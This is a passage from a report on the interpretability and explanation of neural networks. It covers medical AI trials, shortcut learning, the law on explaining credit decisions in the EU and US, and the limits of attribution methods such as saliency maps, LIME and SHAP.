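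In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the woman's next screening, or within two years if she was no longer due for screening.

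| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists who had the program found a larger share of cancers with no increase in false alarms. They also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The result for interval cancers is less certain. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of almost a fifth. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, and the upper end of the interval was just within that limit.

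None of this required anyone to explain the network. For a hospital that screens similar women with similar equipment, the trial is better evidence than an explanation of the program's weights would be, because it measured what the hospital cares about. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening.

The trial can't show that the program saves lives, because its published outcomes concern cancers rather than deaths. The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the control group had 93. Together with the detection rates, these figures imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with the program and 262 without it. That is about 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer diagnosed between screenings. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm.

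Radiologists also still read every mammogram in the trial, so it provides little evidence about how the network would perform alone. The program was version 1.7.0 of a product called Transpara (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). If the company retrains it, the new version is a different network, and the trial's results apply to it only if it behaves similarly.

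This last difficulty is central to Grote's reply to London in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023). Doctors can often expect a drug to work about as well outside a trial as it did inside, if the participants were representative, although philosophers dispute how far this holds. But a network can become less accurate when it is moved to another hospital in the same city, because that hospital uses different cameras, labels its data differently or treats different patients. Grote's example is a network for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because of poor lighting.

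However, the staff in Thailand could see that something was wrong, and nobody could have learned about the lighting by studying the network's weights. Their experience supports London's demand for testing in each new setting more than it supports a demand for explanations. A fault that raises a network's test score is harder to catch.

### High scores from shortcuts

A network uses a shortcut when it relies on a pattern that predicts the right answer in the available data but has no dependable connection to what people want it to detect. The grass beside Pomerleau's roads was a shortcut. If the training and test data come from the same source, a shortcut works equally well on both, so using it raises the network's test score.

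John Zech and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 with neural networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They collected 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. A network trained on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

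Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's training images but only 1.2% of the NIH's, so a network could do well just by recognizing the hospital. About 92% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. A rule could simply rank every Mount Sinai image as more suspicious than every NIH image. Given one image with pneumonia and one without, it would rank them correctly about 73% of the time (0.92 × 0.80) and tie them about 25% of the time. Counting half the ties gives an AUC of about 0.86, close to the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured. This rule uses no information about the lungs, yet its calculated AUC is higher than the real network's AUC in Indiana.

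Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the source of an image, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. To check whether this mattered for diagnosis, they varied how common pneumonia was at each source in the training data. When one source had ten times the rate of the other, the network's score rose on images from those two sources but not on images from Indiana. When the rates were equal, its performance carried over to Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks exploited differences between hospitals, though we can't tell from it how much of the original score of 0.931 came from this.

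The problem also appeared during the pandemic, in networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Grote describes a 2021 study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, which found that many of these networks relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. These cues can predict the diagnosis when, for example, the images of sick and healthy people come from different collections.

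Researchers can reduce the risk by collecting more varied data or removing misleading cues, but Grote doubts that either is enough in medicine. Privacy rules keep data sets small, and an image contains too many possible cues for anyone to remove them all. Zech and colleagues noticed their model's shortcut by testing the model at an outside hospital. Such tests catch many shortcuts but miss any that also work at the outside hospital.

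The Swedish trial is less vulnerable to this problem than a test on stored images, because it took place in ordinary screening, where the program could raise the number of cancers found only by directing radiologists to real ones. If the program used some odd regularity, it still helped radiologists find cancers in Sweden at the time, but nobody can tell from the trial whether that regularity would hold elsewhere.

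### How much a clean test record can establish

Testing also has a purely statistical limit. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that its failures are independent. The chance that it gets through n tests without a single failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, we can set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

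If a system passes 10,000 tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were any higher, 10,000 tests in a row would pass less than one time in twenty. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't rule out 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 failures.

Halving the bound on the failure rate takes twice as many tests. Getting it down to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and a single failure raises the number needed. This is not a serious obstacle for mammography, because radiologists miss cancers often enough that a trial of 100,000 women can measure the rate, and each mistake affects one patient. But if one failure could kill hundreds of people, even a rate of one in a million may be too high, and few developers can run enough realistic tests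 to show that the rate is lower.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble real use, and both assumptions are easy to break. If 10,000 test images come from only 100 patients, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests. Now suppose that 99% of real cases are like the tests and the system never fails on them, but the other 1% involve a new scanner, on which it fails half the time. The overall failure rate is then 5 in 1,000, or five million failures in a billion uses, which is about 17 times the bound.

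The same arithmetic applies to readable models, drugs and human experts. But knowing how a system works can also justify confidence about untested cases, if the knowledge is good enough. Structural engineers, as London points out, know the forces on a bridge well enough to calculate how it will behave under loads that nobody has tried. But London argues that such knowledge is rare in medicine, and at present it is also rare for large networks. That is a reason to rely on testing where it is adequate, but the lack of an alternative doesn't make a clean test record stronger evidence where testing is inadequate.

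### Is interpretability what people want?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan questions the demand for interpretability more directly in *Against Interpretability* (2020). Krishnan argues that the word has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that they usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a decision. In Krishnan's view, they then mistake one possible solution for the problem and overlook other solutions.

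An auditor can detect discrimination without examining a model's weights. Suppose a lender's model wrongly rejects 8% of the reliable borrowers in one group and 16% in another. The auditor can find this difference by comparing the model's decisions with what happened to borrowers, or with the judgments of a trusted reviewer. Tracing every calculation in the model might not show whether its decisions are fair.

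Krishnan also distinguishes what causes an output from what justifies it. *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri 2021), a summary of the paper, repeats Krishnan's comparison with a person who is asked to defend an answer and describes how their neurons are firing. The description might be perfectly accurate and still give no reason to believe the answer.

Lipton's distinctions between kinds of transparency partly answer the charge of vagueness, because a researcher can say which kind they mean. The argument about ends is harder to answer, and it is right about any failure that people can name in advance. The lender's auditor, for example, knew which groups to compare. But with the chest X-rays, someone had to suspect that the hospital mattered before anyone could test for it, and researchers on the pneumonia project of the 1990s discovered the asthma pattern only because a readable model had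 also learned it. Looking inside a model can reveal problems that nobody had thought to test for. Krishnan's argument therefore narrows the case for interpretability but does not remove it. Pedeferri notes that Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

### Do people judge machines more strictly than each other?

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that people apply a double standard when they reject a neural network for being opaque, because human decisions can be opaque too. People often misunderstand their own motives and invent reasons afterwards, but nobody asks them for a record of their brain activity. A doctor who gives reasons for a diagnosis may not know what led to it, and a loan officer may be swayed by an applicant's clothes in the first few seconds and later cite income.

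Zerilli and colleagues support some kind of right to explanations, but they object to demanding the wrong kind. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three levels at which we can explain behavior. Suppose Mary stays home on Saturday night. We could describe the molecules in her body, or how the parts of her brain work together, or we could say that she wants to buy a house and spent too much last week. People use the last kind of explanation to justify decisions. Zerilli and colleagues want algorithms to give something comparable, such as the factors that counted most for and against a loan. They think explanations of a network's internal design are usually unnecessary.

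Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues think, based on some evidence, that people demand more transparency from algorithms than from humans because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide, as Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society. If so, the feeling that human decisions are transparent is poor evidence that they are. A stricter standard for machines might still be justified for some other reason.

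Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh offer one such reason, using the example of the Boeing 737 Max that crashed off Indonesia in 2018, killing 189 people. An automatic system had pushed the plane's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. At Dennett's level of beliefs and desires, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That description is accurate but useless to anyone trying to prevent another crash. Investigators needed to know that the design allowed one broken sensor to trigger the system. Unlike a doctor's brain, a machine has a design that engineers can change and are responsible for. The system was ordinary software rather than a neural network, so the case shows why design explanations are valuable, but not that anyone can get them for a neural network.

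In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that networks are as transparent as people, but denies that this settles whether people should rely on them. Human minds are opaque in similar ways, and people have long experience of how they go wrong. Networks differ in their data, design and goals, and they change quickly, so the same amount of opacity can hide a greater variety of mistakes. For example, a network trained on biased decisions may copy the bias, but Hill worries that it may also develop new forms of discrimination that nobody knows to look for.

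Hill exaggerates how uniform people are, since two experienced radiologists can disagree about the same image. But the evidence on shortcuts supports Hill's main point. A hospital can guess many of the ways a tired radiologist might fail, but few would have guessed that a network would diagnose Covid-19 from the edge of an image. Zerilli and colleagues are right that nobody should reject a network merely because its workings are obscure. But the stricter standard makes sense where people have less reason to expect a network's unseen mistakes to be familiar.

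### Opaque models in science

Scientists can often get around the problem by using a network to find an idea and then justifying the idea without it. The philosopher Eamon Duede argues that opacity matters mainly when scientists treat a network's output as a finding in its own right. If they only use the output to decide where to look, they don't need to know how the network produced it.

Duede's best example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians describe knots by their geometry and also by their algebra, and they suspected an undiscovered connection between the two. In 2021 Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict an algebraic number called the signature from a knot's geometric properties. It was right about 78% of the time, far too often for chance. By measuring how strongly the prediction responded to each input, they found that three geometric quantities did most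 of the work. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the slope, and guessed a formula. They found counterexamples, revised it and proved that for a large class of knots

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here σ(K) is the signature of knot K, vol(K) is the volume of the space around the knot, inj(K) measures how narrow that space gets, and c is a fixed number. The formula limits how far the slope can be from twice the signature. Anyone who doubts it can check the proof, which does not use the network.

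Duede's other example is weaker. In 2018 DeVries and colleagues trained a network to predict where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. Its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the standard theory. They then found that three known physical quantities, including the largest change in shear stress, explained nearly all the variation in its predictions. In Duede's view, the network helped scientists find a better theory that they can justify on physical grounds. But in 2019 Mignan and Broccardo matched the network's accuracy with a logistic regression that had only two parameters. The network may still have helped scientists notice useful quantities, but they did not need an opaque model to predict aftershocks that well.

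Duede's argument does not cover cases in which scientists have no independent way to check an output. A model can also predict correctly without containing a theory that scientists could extract. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Vafa and colleagues trained models on the orbits of planets. The models predicted the planets' paths accurately, but probing showed that they had not learned Newton's laws. A physicist who took such a model apart would learn how it makes predictions, but not why planets move as they do.

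Conversely, a network may find something true that people can't follow. Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to soon produce solutions in physics that no physicist understands, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science", because physicists want to understand nature from first principles as well as predict it. Independent checking does not solve this problem, because a proof or an experiment can establish that a result is correct even if nobody understands why. Krenn hopes that new tools, perhaps based on AI, will break such solutions into manageable pieces.

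Been Kim of Google DeepMind and colleagues have tried to teach people concepts that a neural network has learned. They worked with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. They searched its activations for concepts that rarely appear in human games, and kept those they could teach to a weaker version of the program. Four grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and tried a new set of positions. All four did better after studying the moves.

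This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers tested only four players and compared each one only with their own earlier score, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The players' comments suggested they understood some of the ideas behind the moves, but Newsroom America reports that it is difficult to tell how completely. Chess also makes teaching unusually easy, because a strong program can supply any number of positions along with good moves. Science has no obvious equivalent, and a physicist who could pick the right answer but not explain it to colleagues would probably not be satisfied.

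## What does the law require to be explained?

European and American law both require a lender to give reasons for refusing someone credit, and neither makes an exception for models that are hard to understand. The required reasons mostly concern which facts about the applicant counted and how they affected the decision. A lender can give these reasons without knowing what any neuron in its network does. They are close to the kind of explanation Zerilli and colleagues favored.

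### The dispute over European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if it has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it or if the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 also lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

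The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs that set out the law's purposes, but not in either article. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals do not create rights by themselves. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi of the University of Oxford therefore argued that the GDPR entitled people only to general information about how a system works, not to the reasons for their own result. On that reading, a bank could send every customer the same leaflet. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision.

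### The ten-euro phone contract

The EU's highest court largely resolved this dispute in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract. An Austrian operator had turned down a customer, identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more. According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, the information the agency sent CK showed that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment the operator had relied on.

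In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The agency gave CK nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, thought the agency had done enough. CK went back to court, and the judges in Vienna asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what exactly the agency had to tell her. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court answered that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result in their own case. Like Selbst and Powles, it reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

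The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must give an explanation even if the calculation is complex. The judges added that it might be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

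This last suggestion matters a great deal for neural networks, because anyone who can run a network can change an input and see what happens to the output. An expert in Vienna had wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. That would suit a points-based scorecard or one of Caruana's additive models, but a neural network may have no separate value for each factor, because the effect of one input can depend on all the others.

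The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the agency's account. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the judges ruled that a country cannot decide the question in advance. Their solution deals well with secrecy, the first of Burrell's three kinds of opacity, but it does not help with the third, because a company that doesn't understand its own network has no explanation to give the court.

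The phone operator refused CK, but the credit agency had the duty to explain. In an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA, the same court had held that a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. An agency therefore cannot avoid the rules just because its customer sent the rejection.

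### The AI Act, mostly postponed

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement. Article 13 requires the provider, the company that develops a system, to make it transparent enough for users to interpret its output and to supply instructions. If a decision seriously harms someone's interests, Article 86 lets that person ask the deployer, such as a bank that uses the system, to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

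The two articles are meant to work together. agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains to deployers that the provider's instructions should contain what the bank needs to prepare its explanation. Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of a system's output, while Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated ones.

Most of this has no practical effect yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 13 will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change Article 86, which formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

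However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those the EU postponed. The most natural reading is that nobody can yet use Article 86 against a bank. The transitional rules support this reading, because the Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the postponed date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A private bank that starts using a scoring network in early 2027 and never redesigns it might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Banks will also have a reason to argue that retraining a network does not count as redesigning it.

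Some of the Act's other duties did start on time, including the transparency requirements of Article 50, which took effect on 2 August 2026 (Kowalski, 2026). But those requirements mainly concern telling people that they are dealing with an AI system or looking at AI-generated material. A person refused a loan by an automated system in December 2026 still relies mainly on the GDPR for a right to an explanation under EU law.

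### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have a narrower but more specific duty. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal. The notice must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

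The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender must include every principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car counted heavily, the notice must list it, even if its connection with repaying a loan is unclear. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may list "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived at their address too briefly.

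The official guidance on complex models has been less stable than the regulation. In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular saying that lenders could not excuse themselves by saying their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand", as the ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders could rely on the checklist in the sample forms only if the reasons they chose were specific and were the principal ones. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

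The withdrawal removed the bureau's advice about complex models but left the duty in place. A 2026 amendment to Regulation B also left it in place. The changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programs. One of them eliminated the "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its results, even without intent.

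It is less clear whether new guidance has replaced the old. Liput (2026) wrote in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the bureau issued another circular on complex models in May 2026. Liput runs a company that sells risk-management tools to lenders, and the description closely matches the withdrawn 2022 circular, so the claim needs confirmation from the bureau. In November 2026, the advocacy group Better Markets criticized another regulator, the OCC, which supervises national banks. The group said the OCC's AI guidance ignored the fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

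### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's neural network uses 40 facts about each applicant to estimate the chance that they will fail to repay. The bank automatically refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 8%, and Anna's is 11%. To find reasons, the bank runs the network again several times. Each time it replaces one of Anna's facts with the typical value among applicants who only just passed, and leaves the others unchanged. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

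| Fact | Anna | Typical applicant who just passed | Anna's risk after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts as a share of yearly income | 45% | 30% | 7.4% |
| Missed payments in the past year | 2 | 0 | 8.6% |
| Years at current address | 1 | 4 | 9.3% |
| Years in current job | 3 | 4 | 10.8% |

In the United States, the bank could list Anna's missed payments, length of residence and debts relative to income as its reasons. In the EU, it would have to tell her in plain language which of her data it used and how they led to the refusal. It could add that the network would have accepted her if her debts had been 30% of her income and nothing else had been different. Anna could then ask for a person to review the decision. If the bank's records included a loan she had repaid, she would know what to challenge.

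The bank needed only to run its network a few more times. It didn't have to know which neurons respond to debt, how the network combines debt with the other 39 facts, or why training made years at an address matter. Years at an address might matter because people who move often are more likely to miss bills, or because a short stay can suggest that someone is a recent immigrant. The American notice could say "length of residence" either way, so Anna could not tell which reason was true.

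Stated reasons can still reveal some faults. If a hospital had sent a pneumonia patient home and explained that a history of asthma had lowered the patient's estimated risk, the patient or a doctor could have objected immediately. This works when the fault is visible in a single input and the explanation includes whether that input raised or lowered the estimate. Regulation B requires only a list of factors, which would have been less useful.

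The list of reasons also depends on which applicants the bank uses for comparison. The CFPB commentary describes two acceptable methods for credit scores. One compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people at or slightly above the passing mark, and the other with the average among all applicants. The bank's test adapts the first method to a network that gives no separate score for each factor. Suppose the bank used all applicants instead, and they had typically spent nine years at their address. If using nine years for Anna lowered her risk to 7.1% and the other rows stayed the same, length of residence would move from third place to first. Both lists would accurately describe how the network responds to a change, but they would suggest different main reasons for the refusal.

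### Reasons to contest and accounts of the computation

The law mostly requires reasons that a person can understand and contest, while researchers who study networks want a true account of how the network computed its output. These aims overlap because European law requires a company to explain the principles it actually applied, and Regulation B requires a lender to give the factors it actually scored. An explanation that names the wrong factors therefore fails both the legal test and the researchers' test of faithfulness. But a correct list of factors can satisfy Regulation B even if a researcher could learn almost nothing from it about how the network computed the output from the input.

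Even a faithful explanation may not tell Anna what she most wants to know, whether the bank was wrong about her. The table shows what moved the estimate of 11%, but not whether 11% was a good estimate for someone in her position. Checking that would require comparing the network's predictions with what happened to similar borrowers. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that three researchers in Germany have shown mathematically that the most popular explanation methods cannot reveal whether a decision was wrong. The right to contest a decision is therefore much less useful when the mistake is in the network than when it is in the applicant's records.

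## Do methods that explain single decisions show what the network did?

The most common methods for explaining a single decision give each input a score for how much it contributed to the output. These scores describe how the output responds to certain changes in the input, but not how the network computed the output. Some popular methods describe even that response poorly, and may produce much the same picture whatever the network has learned. The scores are still useful for finding suspicious patterns, as long as someone then tests those patterns.

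Anna's bank replaced one fact at a time and ran its network again. Saliency maps, LIME and Shapley values also estimate how the output would change if the input did, but they change the input in different ways.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map colors each pixel of an image according to how strongly the network's output responds to it. If S(x) is the network's score for one possible answer, such as "dog", the simplest map is the derivative of that score with respect to every pixel:

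E(x) = ∂S/∂x

A program runs the network on the image, picks the score to explain and works backward through the layers to get the score's derivatives with respect to the pixels. Training does the same for the weights, which stay fixed here. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced maps of this kind, which could also help a program outline objects without a network trained for outlining.

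A derivative describes only tiny changes. Suppose a network's risk score rises by 0.1 for each degree of fever from 37°C to 40°C and then stays flat. For a patient at 41°C the derivative is zero, although the fever is the reason for the high score. A method called Integrated Gradients deals with this by choosing a baseline input x̄, such as a normal temperature or a black image, and averaging the derivative along the line from the baseline to the actual input:

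IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

From 37°C to 41°C the derivative is 0.1 for three quarters of the way and zero for the rest, so it averages 0.075. Multiplying this average by four degrees gives 0.3, the whole rise in the score.

There are many other variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps for several noisy copies of an image. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it moves back through the layers, which makes the map look cleaner. Grad-CAM uses derivatives at a late layer instead of at the pixels and produces a coarse heatmap. Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation.

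### LIME

LIME fits a simple model to a network's behavior around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any kind of model, because it only needs to run the model and never looks inside. It works as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts that people can recognize, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make thousands of copies with random parts missing, for example by graying out patches.
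3. Run the network on every copy.
4. Fit a weighted sum that predicts the network's outputs from which parts are present, counting the copies most like the original most heavily.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here f(z) is the network's output for the altered copy z, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which parts of the original the copy still has. D measures how far the copy is from the original x, and σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with that distance. The penalty Ω(g) rules out explanations with more than a chosen number of parts.

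People have to choose the parts, the distance and σ, and different choices can produce different explanations. Explanations may also differ between runs because the copies are random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook these uncertainties. Explanations of this form also cannot express some reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", which nobody could explain by pointing to a patch.

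### Shapley values

SHAP borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In the version that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, the members are the inputs and the winnings are the model's output. The method starts with no inputs, adds them one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. The order can matter, so an input's score is its average change over every possible order:

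φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. Here n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the output when the model has only the inputs in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Suppose a model's output is 0 with neither of two factors, 0.2 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. There are two possible orders:

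| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| B, then A | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.5 |

So A receives 0.4 and B receives 0.5, which add up to the output of 0.9. But A and B would produce only 0.5 if their separate effects simply added up. The other 0.4 appears only when both are present, and the formula gives half of it to each without recording that it did so. Two quite different models would get the same scores:

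| How A and B combine | A alone | B alone | Both | Scores for A and B | Output without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They strengthen each other | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.3 |
| They act separately | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| They partly duplicate each other | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.7 |

If a bank refuses anyone with an output above 0.4, an applicant who gets rid of factor A will be accepted under the first model and refused under the other two. The applicant can't tell from the Shapley values which model the bank is using.

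Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores sum to the output, missing inputs get zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes in a way that makes that input matter more. This is a good reason to prefer Shapley values to other ways of dividing up an output, but it gives no reason to think that dividing up the output will answer the user's question.

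Most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP averages the output over values the missing input might have had. To simplify this, programs often assume that inputs are independent, and may then run the network on impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The 40 facts about Anna also form about a trillion sets, so programs can only try a sample of them. One sampling method, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with a special choice of weights.

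### Saliency maps of networks with random weights

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on networks that recognize photographs, digits and clothing. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting at the output, and compared the map at each stage with the original.

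Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as they should. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed, even when the whole network was random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. People could still make out a bird after several layers had been randomized, because the method multiplies derivatives by pixel values, which keeps the picture itself visible. But the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped matching the original almost immediately.

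In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels but could only guess on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer. Some saliency maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network. An outline of the bird looks like a sensible explanation because a person would look at the bird too.

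Failing the test isn't decisive evidence against a method, however. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. It used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation picked out the right object and produced different maps for trained and random networks, so it passed, as did plain gradients. Passing also proves little, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

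### How often the methods disagree

Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same decision. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods on tables, news articles and photographs. For a network that sorted news by topic, they looked at the 11 words each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of those words had the same rank on both lists.

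For photographs, agreement between the methods depended on the size of the image parts they ranked. LIME and SHAP ranked large patches in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad ranked individual pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had run into such conflicts at work. One had seen a bankruptcy count toward refusing a loan under one method and toward approving it under another. In a separate study, the researchers showed people conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. In 86% of responses, people either relied on a rule of thumb, such as a favorite method, or did not know what to do.

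The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. Consider the two-neuron network from the start of the report, whose output is 1 when exactly one input is on. With both on, the output is 0 and the derivative for each input is −1, because a small decrease in either one raises the output by the same amount. If a missing input is treated as off, each input's Shapley value is 0, because the input adds 1 when it comes first and subtracts 1 when it comes second. Both calculations are correct, but anyone who reads a score of 0 as "this input doesn't matter" will be mistaken, because switching off either input changes the output from 0 to 1.

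### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this kind of mistake is a general risk. Its main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline, such as the training data. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's effect.

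Suppose a user wants to know whether raising one input slightly would raise or lower the output, and decides by some rule that looks only at the scores. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is how reliably the rule detects one of the two behaviors, and specificity is how reliably it detects the other. Each is measured on the model where the rule does worst. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit.

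The theorem requires two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about. A single training example outside that range can be enough to meet the baseline condition. Second, the possible models must include ones that behave in any given way near the actual input and vary freely elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption, but linear models don't, and the scores give the right answer for linear models.

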